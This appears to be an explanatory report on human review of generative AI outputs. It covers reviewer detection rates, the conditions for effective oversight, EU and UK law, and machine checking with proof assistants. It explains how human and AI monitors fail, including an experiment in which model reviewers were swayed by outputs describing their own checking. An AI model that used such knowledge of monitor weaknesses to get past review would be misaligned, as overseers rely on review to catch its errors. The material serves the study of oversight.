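# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of Generative AI in Decision-Making: Limits and Conditions of Validity

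## What is human-in-the-loop oversight of generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces open-ended material, such as text, computer code or images, in response to a request. Most systems that organisations use for writing and analysis run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and build answers piece by piece. Older decision software usually returned a single prediction or risk score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that generated text is harder to check. A long answer often has no single correct version to compare it with, and it can contain hallucinations, false or invented statements that read like facts.

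Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person, the reviewer, must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, this is the safeguard that people propose most often for AI in high-stakes work. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) gives a typical official version, in which a named person checks the facts, judges whether the output suits its purpose and accepts responsibility for it. Whether the review protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does, but the record shows the same approved decision whether the reviewer read the output carefully or signed without reading it.

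Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, apply the word "decision" to anything a decision process delivers, including a recommendation, and note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision. For judging a review, it is more useful to define a decision narrowly, as a determination that takes effect for someone, such as the refusal of a benefit. An unapproved draft is not yet a decision in this sense, but it may still settle the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, warns that a process becomes automated in effect when people accept an output mainly because a system produced it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites police in Durham, England, who had the final say on whether a suspect went into custody or rehabilitation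 but frequently followed an algorithm's risk category.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

People use "in the loop" loosely, and some writers include anyone who labels data or gives feedback to a system. Baum and Laux propose a stricter test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be issued without the person, that person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system carries on by default and the person can only stop or change the result, that person is on the loop and works as a "switch". A screen that asks for approval may look almost identical to one that allows ten minutes to object, but when the reviewer is absent, cases that need approval wait while those open to objection go through.

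An auditor who reviews last week's decisions can have the system retrained or the rules changed, which helps future applicants but comes too late to stop decisions already in force. Review after a delay is not always an audit, however. If an office holds a week's decisions and releases them only after review, Baum and Laux still treat the review as intervention in time, because the office can correct the decisions before they take effect.

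Each arrangement has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping (approval without real examination) when too many cases arrive. Monitoring keeps most of the speed, but the people watching become less vigilant over time. Review of aggregate performance can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also argue for several layers. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report, a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

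In practice, the boundaries between types of oversight are not always clear. Under Oregon's guidance, sampling counts as sufficient human review for some repetitive work, such as AI-assisted reading of scanned documents. If a clerk examines one scan in ten, coverage, the share of outputs that a reviewer examines, is 10%. Such spot checks may be a sensible use of the clerk's time, but the other nine scans have no human in the loop in the strict sense.

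### Three arrangements in organisations

In *Beyond the Principle*, a study for the information systems conference AMCIS, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) looked at how eight organisations had put human review of generative AI into practice. They found three recurring arrangements.

In AI Recommendation, the system produces an output and the user verifies it. In AI-Supported Work, people do the core of the work themselves and the AI contributes at set checkpoints. In AI-Led Workflows, the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions.

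Reviewers probably know very different amounts about the case under these arrangements. A caseworker who has already read the file and interviewed the applicant can compare an AI-written summary with what she knows. A colleague who receives a finished recommendation has to go back to the file to form his own view, and a supervisor at a late checkpoint in an AI-led process may see only what the earlier steps passed on. Ozturk and Hartzel conclude that uniform oversight fails and that the workable arrangement depends on characteristics of the task. Their evidence is qualitative and concerns what organisations regard as workable, so it cannot show which arrangement catches the most errors.

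Nevada's unemployment appeals process is a public example of AI recommending decisions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state holds a hearing by video, software transcribes it, and an AI system compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. The system then recommends a decision to an appeals referee, who verifies the findings and the law. The referee must sign off on the ruling, so the referee is a gate. The Nevada Independent reported that when the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency said it had fixed both faults.

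### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system drafts a decision on each application, and one of six reviewers compares the draft with the file before the office sends out the decision. Each reviewer spends six hours a day on this work. A careful check takes 12 minutes, so each reviewer can complete 30 checks a day and the office can complete 180.

| Quantity | Invented value |
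|---|---|
| Reviewing capacity (C), the total reviewing time per day | 36 hours |
| Review time (w), the time for one careful check | 12 minutes |
| Volume (V), the number of drafts that need a decision per day | 180 |
| Error rate (e), the share of drafts that are wrong in a way that would cause harm | 2% |
| Detection rate (d), the share of examined errors that a reviewer recognises | 80% |
| Wrong drafts that arrive per day | 3.6 |
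| Wrong decisions that pass per day | 0.72 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Of the 180 daily drafts, 2% (3.6) are wrong, and reviewers fail to recognise a fifth of those, or 0.72. Over a hypothetical working year of 250 days, reviewers would receive 900 wrong drafts, and 180 of them would become decisions. The calculation assumes that reviewers examine every draft and correct every error they recognise. They would have no spare time, since the 180 daily drafts take up all 36 hours.

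### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a reviewer, rejecting a wrong draft is a hit and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a sound draft is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. The detection rate of 80% is a hit rate. It does not measure how many sound drafts the reviewers also reject, so a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting every draft.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion, which a single accuracy figure mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong drafts from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem they require before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

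In the simplest version of the theory, sound and wrong drafts each produce a bell-shaped spread of "suspicion" in the reviewer's mind, with equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. In the invented office, one team catches 80% of wrong drafts and rejects 10% of sound ones, while another catches 90% and rejects 20%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.1, so they are equally good at telling wrong drafts from sound ones, but the second team objects more readily. With 180 drafts a day, it would let through 0.36 errors instead of 0.72 and raise about 35 false alarms instead of about 18. Even for the first team, roughly six in seven objections concern sound drafts, because sound drafts are far more common.

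How quick to object should a reviewer be? The answer depends on how rare errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for people who work with automated aids. In the standard model, the reviewer should object when the evidence is more typical of a wrong draft than of a sound one by at least this factor:

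(share of sound drafts ÷ share of wrong drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

At a 2% error rate the first term is 49. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, also an invented figure, the threshold is 4.9. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 49, and a sensible reviewer will object only to glaring problems. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is careless, and equally weak evidence that the drafts are good.

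*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which hit rates stayed high while a false-alarm rate rose sharply, though the reviewers were five language models, not people. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and the evidence of the error was always visible. The researchers varied how elaborately each recommendation described its own checking. Hit rates stayed at 99% or higher throughout, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no description to 96% with the most detailed one. A test that counted only caught errors would have missed this increase. People may respond differently to such descriptions, so the result supports measuring both rates but can't be used to predict what would happen in an office like the invented one.

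### What "limiting harm" can mean

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right kind of standard because it concerns results, not just whether a person is present. However, an office can make harm less likely without making it less severe, or the reverse.

It can mean a lower share of wrong decisions or a lower number of them. In the invented office, review cuts the share from 2% to 0.4%. If the office then doubles its staff and its drafts, the share stays at 0.4%, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 0.72 to 1.44 a day. A manager who reports only the share will miss this increase.

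The most demanding meaning is a ceiling on total loss. This requires one more quantity, the harm per error (H), which is the average loss caused by an error that passes review. At an illustrative €1,000 per error, the office's expected loss is €720 a day. This is an average, so limiting it does not cap the loss on any particular day. If errors occur independently, the office will let no wrong decision through on about half of all days, and three or more on about one day in 27. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a drafting system that applies the wrong law, as Nevada's did in testing, may repeat the mistake in every similar case, and a reviewer who overlooks it once may overlook it all week. Harm also varies, since a €20 underpayment and the loss of a family's whole income each count as one error.

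### Where the doubt comes from

Doubts about human supervision of machines are much older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discussed the operators of industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft crews. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the tasks they cannot work out how to automate to people. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching gives operators no practice in controlling the plant, so their skills decline, and they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and skill matters most. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened.

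Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. When a computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can, the person cannot verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

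More recently, Mitchell and colleagues have applied the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents the most pessimistic version, arguing that human review cannot keep pace with growing AI output. Naito adds that a plant has normal ranges for temperature and pressure that don't depend on the operator's judgment, whereas someone reading generated text must often rely on a personal sense of what a sound argument looks like.

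The analogy holds only in part. Bainbridge's vigilance evidence concerns people who watch and wait, whereas a reviewer in the loop has to act on every draft. But errors are rare in both cases. Each reviewer in the invented office reads 30 drafts a day, of which fewer than one is wrong on average. Naito's contrast also fits some parts of a draft better than others. A reviewer can check the dates, sums and income limits in a benefits decision against the file and the statute, but has to judge whether an applicant had good reason to leave a job.

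*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* raises a different objection, about the purpose of the arrangement. With a narrow tool, the person contributes something the tool lacks, such as knowledge of the circumstances. General-purpose AI automates the analysis itself, so an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. This is too strong as a general rule. If writing a decision from scratch takes 40 minutes, another invented figure, the benefits office could write 54 a day by hand but can carefully check 180. A full review still saves time as long as checking is much faster than doing the work, but not where a proper check means redoing the analysis.

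## What must be true for human review to limit harm?

The figure of 0.72 wrong decisions a day in the benefits office rests on the generous assumption that reviewers correct every error they recognise. In a real office, the software may prevent a reviewer from correcting a mistake she has spotted, or her manager may discourage changes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

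### Four conditions and how each can fail

Causal power means that the person can change something that matters, either in the system or in its effects. Suppose the office's software records a reviewer's objection but sends the letter anyway. The reviewer knows that the draft is wrong, pays attention and wants to stop it, yet the applicant still loses the benefit. Similarly, in 2020 the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades using schools' past results. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

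Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would avert it. A reviewer who sees the draft but not the applicant's file lacks this access. Even if she has full authority to reject the draft, she cannot tell a false income figure from a true one. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically.

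Self-control means the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In the benefits office, a reviewer on her 29th draft of the day may have the file open, have the authority to reject the draft, and want to do the job well, yet still read a wrong figure without taking it in.

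A person has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. The EDPS illustrates this condition with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in theory they could understand and override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

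Real failures rarely fit a single category. Robodebt's targets may also have left staff too little time to find out whether a debt was genuine, which would be a failure of epistemic access. In Poland's employment service, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019, and advisers could override it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and says that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More training alone would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

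Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. This is partly true by definition, because "sufficient" knowledge means enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the review. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough. The conditions are therefore useful for finding where a review might fail, but they can't be used to predict how many errors a particular office will stop.

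In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues turn knowledge and power into more practical questions by asking whether the relevant information is available and whether the person can notice it and interpret it correctly. In the benefits office, the decisive payslip may be in the applicant's file but hard to notice because it is on page 40 of a scanned attachment. A reviewer who finds it still has to know whether a one-off bonus counts as income.

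In the framework, intervention depends on whether the person is able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and whether the action is feasible, which includes time, effort and cost. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a 20-minute form, the reviewer has the power to reject but a strong reason not to. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on four cases, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps on paper, but not that filling it in reduces harm.

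### What the reviewer can change

Two reviewers with the same knowledge and motivation may still influence the result to very different degrees. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-in-the-loop arrangements using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the option to stop the program without any output doesn't count.

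In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries to the person, who can only let it finish or stop it. The program computes a total function, which has a fixed output for every input. An office reviewer who can only release or block a draft is in the same position, even though no decision goes out without her approval.

In endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query to a person, whose answer becomes the output. For example, a reviewer rewrites the draft or chooses between several versions. The formal counterpart is a many-one reduction, which converts a problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the oracle's answer unchanged.

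In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, possibly without a fixed limit, and each answer can change what it does next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. The drafting system might prompt a caseworker to explain why the applicant left her job, use the answer to choose the relevant rule, and then request missing evidence.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as unsuitable laws. In trivial monitoring, they expect mostly human failures, such as fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to stop the process. In endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgment, so an incomplete output or a late notification can ruin the review. Involved interaction gives the human more chances to catch a mistake, but it can also lead to unclear roles, exhaustion and many small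 exchanges that change nothing important.

Their example of endpoint action is the 2019 fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which did not involve AI. The system detected the fire but did not show the monitoring office exactly where it was, so the employee on duty could not have located it by paying closer attention. He was on his third day in the job and had no supervisor with him. He sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

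Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because, with the same oracle, a Turing reduction can solve more problems than a many-one reduction. But an abstract oracle, unlike a human reviewer, answers instantly and never tires. They acknowledge this difference, noting that 20 yes-or-no questions in a row are mathematically equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but only the questions are manageable for a person. Their result describes what an arrangement makes possible, but it is little evidence of how often people will use it well.

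"Trivial" is also misleading where stopping is safe. A reviewer who can only block decisions prevents the whole loss when she blocks a payment to a fraudster. But if she blocks a wrong refusal and nobody makes a new decision, the applicant still has no money.

### A formula for the remaining harm

For an error to do no harm, a reviewer must examine the output, recognise the error and manage to stop it. If coverage (c), detection rate (d) and effective intervention (a) are the rates for these steps, review removes the share c·d·a of all errors. The rest pass:

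expected harm per day = V · e · (1 − c · d · a) · H

V, e and H are the volume, error rate and harm per error, as before. The conditions affect different parts of the product. Epistemic access and self-control mostly determine the detection rate, and causal power determines how many recognised errors the reviewer can stop. Poor intentions can lower all three rates, because an unwilling reviewer may skip drafts, read them carelessly or fail to stop errors they recognise.

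If the office's reviewers can stop only half of the errors they recognise, the number of errors that pass each day rises from 0.72 to 3.6 × (1 − 1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 2.16. At the invented €1,000 per error, the expected harm rises from €720 to €2,160 a day, although the reviewers are as good at finding errors as before. Because the three rates multiply, review removes only about half of the errors even when each rate is 80%.

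The office also pays for wrongly rejected good drafts:

cost of false alarms per day = V · (1 − e) · c · f · K

In this formula, f is the false-alarm rate and K is the average cost of one false alarm. The office receives 176.4 sound drafts a day on average. If reviewers reject 10% of them and each rejection costs a hypothetical €100 in delay and extra checking, false alarms cost €1,764 a day.

| Invented arrangement | Harm from passed errors | Cost of false alarms | Total per day |
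|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €3,600 | €0 | €3,600 |
| Review, all recognised errors stopped | €720 | €1,764 | €2,484 |
| Review, half of recognised errors stopped | €2,160 | €1,764 | €3,924 |

With these numbers, a review that stops only half of the recognised errors is worse than no review, even before counting the reviewers' pay. This result depends on an objection costing €100 whether or not it changes the decision. The reviewers could also lower the total cost by objecting less readily. At the threshold of 4.9 from the earlier calculation, they would catch about 62% of the wrong drafts and reject only about 3.5% of the sound ones. If they could stop every error they recognised, the total would fall to about €1,980.

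The formula assumes that the drafts reviewers examine are as likely to be wrong as the rest. An office that examines a random half of its drafts reaches about half of the errors, but if a screening rule puts 90% of the wrong drafts into that half, review can reach 90% of them. Sterz and colleagues list such preselection as a possible aid to oversight. However, reviewers never see the errors that the screening rule misses. The formula also assumes that the errors reviewers catch are as harmful on average as those they miss, so it overstates the remaining harm if reviewers are better at catching serious errors and understates it if they are worse.

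### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed European oversight duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadlines for these systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The oversight article itself is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (*Article 14*).

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them the necessary support, according to Springlex's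 *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

These articles deal well with causal power and fairly well with knowledge. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the version Parliament approved in 2024, found one gap, which is that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. This matters for generated text because a summary can be clear and accurate but still be a wrong basis for a decision if it summarises the wrong applicant's file.

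On self-control, Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. It sets no minimum review time or maximum workload, so a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have two minutes for a check that needs 12. Deployers might have to provide enough time as part of "necessary support", but the phrase is open to dispute. Sterz and colleagues also find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates actions, though its penalties give companies a reason to comply.

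For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. If each person recognises 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they recognise 96%. But their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent when they look at the same misleading pair of photographs, so the real gain is probably smaller.

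By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the credit-score ruling mentioned earlier, a lender had relied heavily on an agency's score. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as apparent endpoint action that was really trivial monitoring, because the person at the lender considered only the score.

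The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on automated decisions, but it does not establish that a person who considers other data will make better decisions. Organisations have a legal incentive to involve someone just enough to avoid the prohibition, which may not be enough to catch errors.

UK law now uses a similar boundary. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The separate rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), have used the same test in full since February 2026. Anyone applying the test under those rules must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated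 evaluation of a person's characteristics. The law firm Stevens & Bolton dates the ICO's updated draft guidance to 31 March 2026, and Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic.

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | UK statutory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Secured by powers to override and stop | Secured in part, since the person needs real influence | Implied by "meaningful" |
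| Epistemic access | Largely secured, except for the input | Secured in part, since the score alone is not enough | Implied by "meaningful" |
| Self-control | Mostly assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Fitting intentions | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Employers don't always recognise when their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many of those using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had called their tools decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Evidence from 30 employers can't establish how common the problem is in the UK, but it does show that a company's own description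 of its review is poor evidence of what that review involves.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, cited by the EDPS, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like a low rejection rate, this figure is consistent with both careful and careless review, so an auditor needs cases with known correct answers to tell them apart.

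### The case against oversight duties, and for them

The best-known critique is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Chiodo and colleagues, these policies restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. Green argues that such rules generally fail to fix the underlying faults of controversial government algorithms, and that they make the algorithms look legitimate and protect vendors and public agencies from accountability.

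The EDPS's 2025 paper makes a related case, listing twelve flawed assumptions about the technology, how people and machines interact, and human behaviour. Designers assume, for instance, that a system will operate only under the conditions they planned for, or that it will hand unusual cases to a person, though it may have no way to recognise them. Organisations also assume that explanations help reviewers. Yet in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose treatments less accurately when they received wrong antidepressant recommendations with simple explanations.

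Other assumptions on the list closely match the conditions, such as that operators have the authority to decide, know what to do and are able to do it. On operators' intentions, the EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with full powers may therefore use those powers to benefit the employer.

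Perhaps the most damaging assumption is that oversight can make up for a poor system. Managers who count on reviewers to find mistakes may test less or accept a cheaper product. Suppose the benefits office switches to a system with an error rate of 6% because it trusts its reviewers. Even if reviewers still stop 80% of all errors, 2.16 errors will pass each day, as many as when reviewers could stop only half of the errors they recognised. At an error rate of 10%, 3.6 will pass, as many as the original system would have produced with no review.

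Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed and point to studies in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. People may also be better than these systems at judging unusual individual cases. The evidence therefore does not show that a duty to have human oversight is useless. How often reviewers catch errors in practice is an empirical question that neither critics nor defenders of oversight can settle by argument.

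Legal duties also have a practical use, because they set a standard against which someone can criticise a bad review. Without them, a company that wants to save money does not have to give reviewers any authority, training or access to the file. When the law requires these, a regulator can ask for them, and the ICO can tell an employer that its "decision support" is really an automated decision.

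Green's objection is much stronger against rules that only require a person to be present than against rules that demand evidence that people can oversee the system. Green himself wants such evidence before anyone relies on human oversight. The EDPS presents a similar proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, "institutionalised distrust", which is designed for the possibility that overseers will be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify their use of the system, rotate supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of the oversight. This would cost more than appointing a reviewer, and a small office might struggle to do it, but the tests would at least provide numbers for the formula.

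### Who takes the blame

If a reviewer misses an error, the reviewer's name is usually still on the decision. M. C. Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, even one they had little means to prevent, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a faulty system may then stay in use.

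They apply the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, a task they class as trivial monitoring. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the person for the next 4.1 seconds. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and gave its first warning at 0.2 seconds, too late for a human to react. Only the employee faced criminal liability.

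An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but the employee had been looking down for about six seconds, reportedly at a programme on her phone. Her inattention partly explains the accident, but it does not excuse the design, because Uber had given her a task that people are known to perform badly. The accident investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

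The conditions help decide how much blame is fair. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The test does not require fitting intentions, so a reviewer who could have stopped an error but chose not to is still responsible. A reviewer who never saw the applicant's file lacked the knowledge to be responsible for missing what it contained. Sterz and colleagues warn that this is an account of moral responsibility, not a guide to legal liability.

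Giving the human more influence can make responsibility harder to trace. In endpoint action, the record shows what the system proposed and what the person decided. In involved interaction, each answer changes the next question, and Chiodo and colleagues argue that even a complete log may not reveal whose contribution caused an error. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. If a caseworker mistakenly enters that an applicant resigned and the system applies the rule for resignations, the log shows where the error began. The problem is more serious in long exchanges, where many small suggestions shape the result.

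For such cases, they suggest looking at how UK courts have treated workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. An employer that accounted for 30% of the exposure time paid 30% of the damages. Dividing responsibility between a reviewer, an office and a software company would be harder, because there is no equally simple measure of what each contributed. A court would need to know at least how long the reviewer had for each check, what she could see and whether the office accepted her earlier objections, and a signed approval record would not by itself show any of these.

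## What changes when a machine can check the output?

So far, a person has had to catch every wrong draft in the benefits office, but a program can check some of the claims in a draft. An output is machine-checkable if a program can determine whether it meets a specification, which is a precise description of what counts as correct. An output is statistically checkable if nobody can prove it right in advance but later outcomes show how often such outputs are wrong. Many outputs are neither machine-checkable nor statistically checkable.

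### Three kinds of claim in one letter

A single document can contain all three. These claims come from an invented letter that refuses a benefit:

| Claim in the letter | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your payslips for March to May add up to €4,210." | Machine-checkable | A program that adds the figures |
| "You will probably find work within six months." | Statistically checkable | Employment records of many similar applicants, six months later |
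| "You had no good reason to leave your job." | Neither | Nothing that a program or later events could supply |

A letter refusing a benefit is only as reliable as the claims on which the refusal depends. If the office refuses the benefit because the applicant left her job without good reason, even a perfect check of her payslips won't show whether she had one. Similarly, in legal work, a program can check whether a cited case exists but not whether it supports the argument.

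In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new mathematical results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the help of the model that had found the arguments, and the model then wrote a version of each argument that a computer could check. OpenAI also claimed that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. No program had checked that claim, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The theorems may all be true, but a reader who assumed the computer check covered the whole announcement would have been misled about how new they were.

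A claim that can be checked in principle may still be expensive to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it, and argue that the danger lies where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. Their distinction between the two costs comes from an economic model, not from measurement, but it is useful here. An office may have a rule that a program could apply exactly and still have no check, because nobody has paid to have the rule written in a form the program can use.

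Asking a second language model whether the first was right is not a machine check in this sense, because the second model can also be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) cites ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own results. Catalini and colleagues add that two AI systems may share blind spots, so their agreement can create false confidence.

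### How a proof assistant works

The strictest machine checks come from proof assistants, programs that verify mathematical arguments written in a formal language. OpenAI used one called Lean. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, so an author can't leave steps to the reader, as ordinary mathematical writing allows.

The process starts with a statement, such as "for every number x ≥ −1, x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0". A proof can then come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model that guesses, and the check is the same in each case. Lean expands the proposed proof into a complete object in which each step names the rule that justifies it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks this object and accepts or rejects it. Technically, the statement is a "type" and the proof must be an object of that type, so the kernel works much like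 a compiler that rejects code that adds a number to a name.

Suppose a language model tries to prove the statement above by rewriting the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1. Lean will reject the step however fluent the surrounding explanation is. The model then has to try again, and may eventually find the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), where both factors are at least 0 for the values of x in question.

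Formal proof search separates an unreliable generator from a reliable checker. A bad generator wastes computing time, but its failed attempts never reach the reader as proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, proposes formal proofs as a way to use language models in mathematics despite their unreliability.

Machine checking can also keep accepted errors from rising with volume. If the benefits office had 18,000 drafts a day instead of 180, its reviewers would let through 72 wrong ones a day instead of 0.72, even if the office could hire enough people to maintain the same standard. A checker that never accepts an invalid proof would let through none at either volume, even if the generator got worse and 90% of its attempts were wrong.

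If the checker has a flaw, the number of invalid proofs it accepts may no longer be zero. An AI system may make thousands of attempts at one theorem, and each invalid one might pass through a gap in the checker. If the checker wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a million, it would accept about ten in ten million invalid attempts. The kernel is kept small so that experts can inspect it line by line and other people can write independent checkers to test the same proofs.

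### Programs, proofs and tests

Program verification applies the same idea to software. A programmer specifies what can be assumed about the program's input and what must be true of its result. A tool then analyzes the code and lists logical statements that must all hold if the code meets the specification. An automatic solver or proof assistant tries to prove each one.

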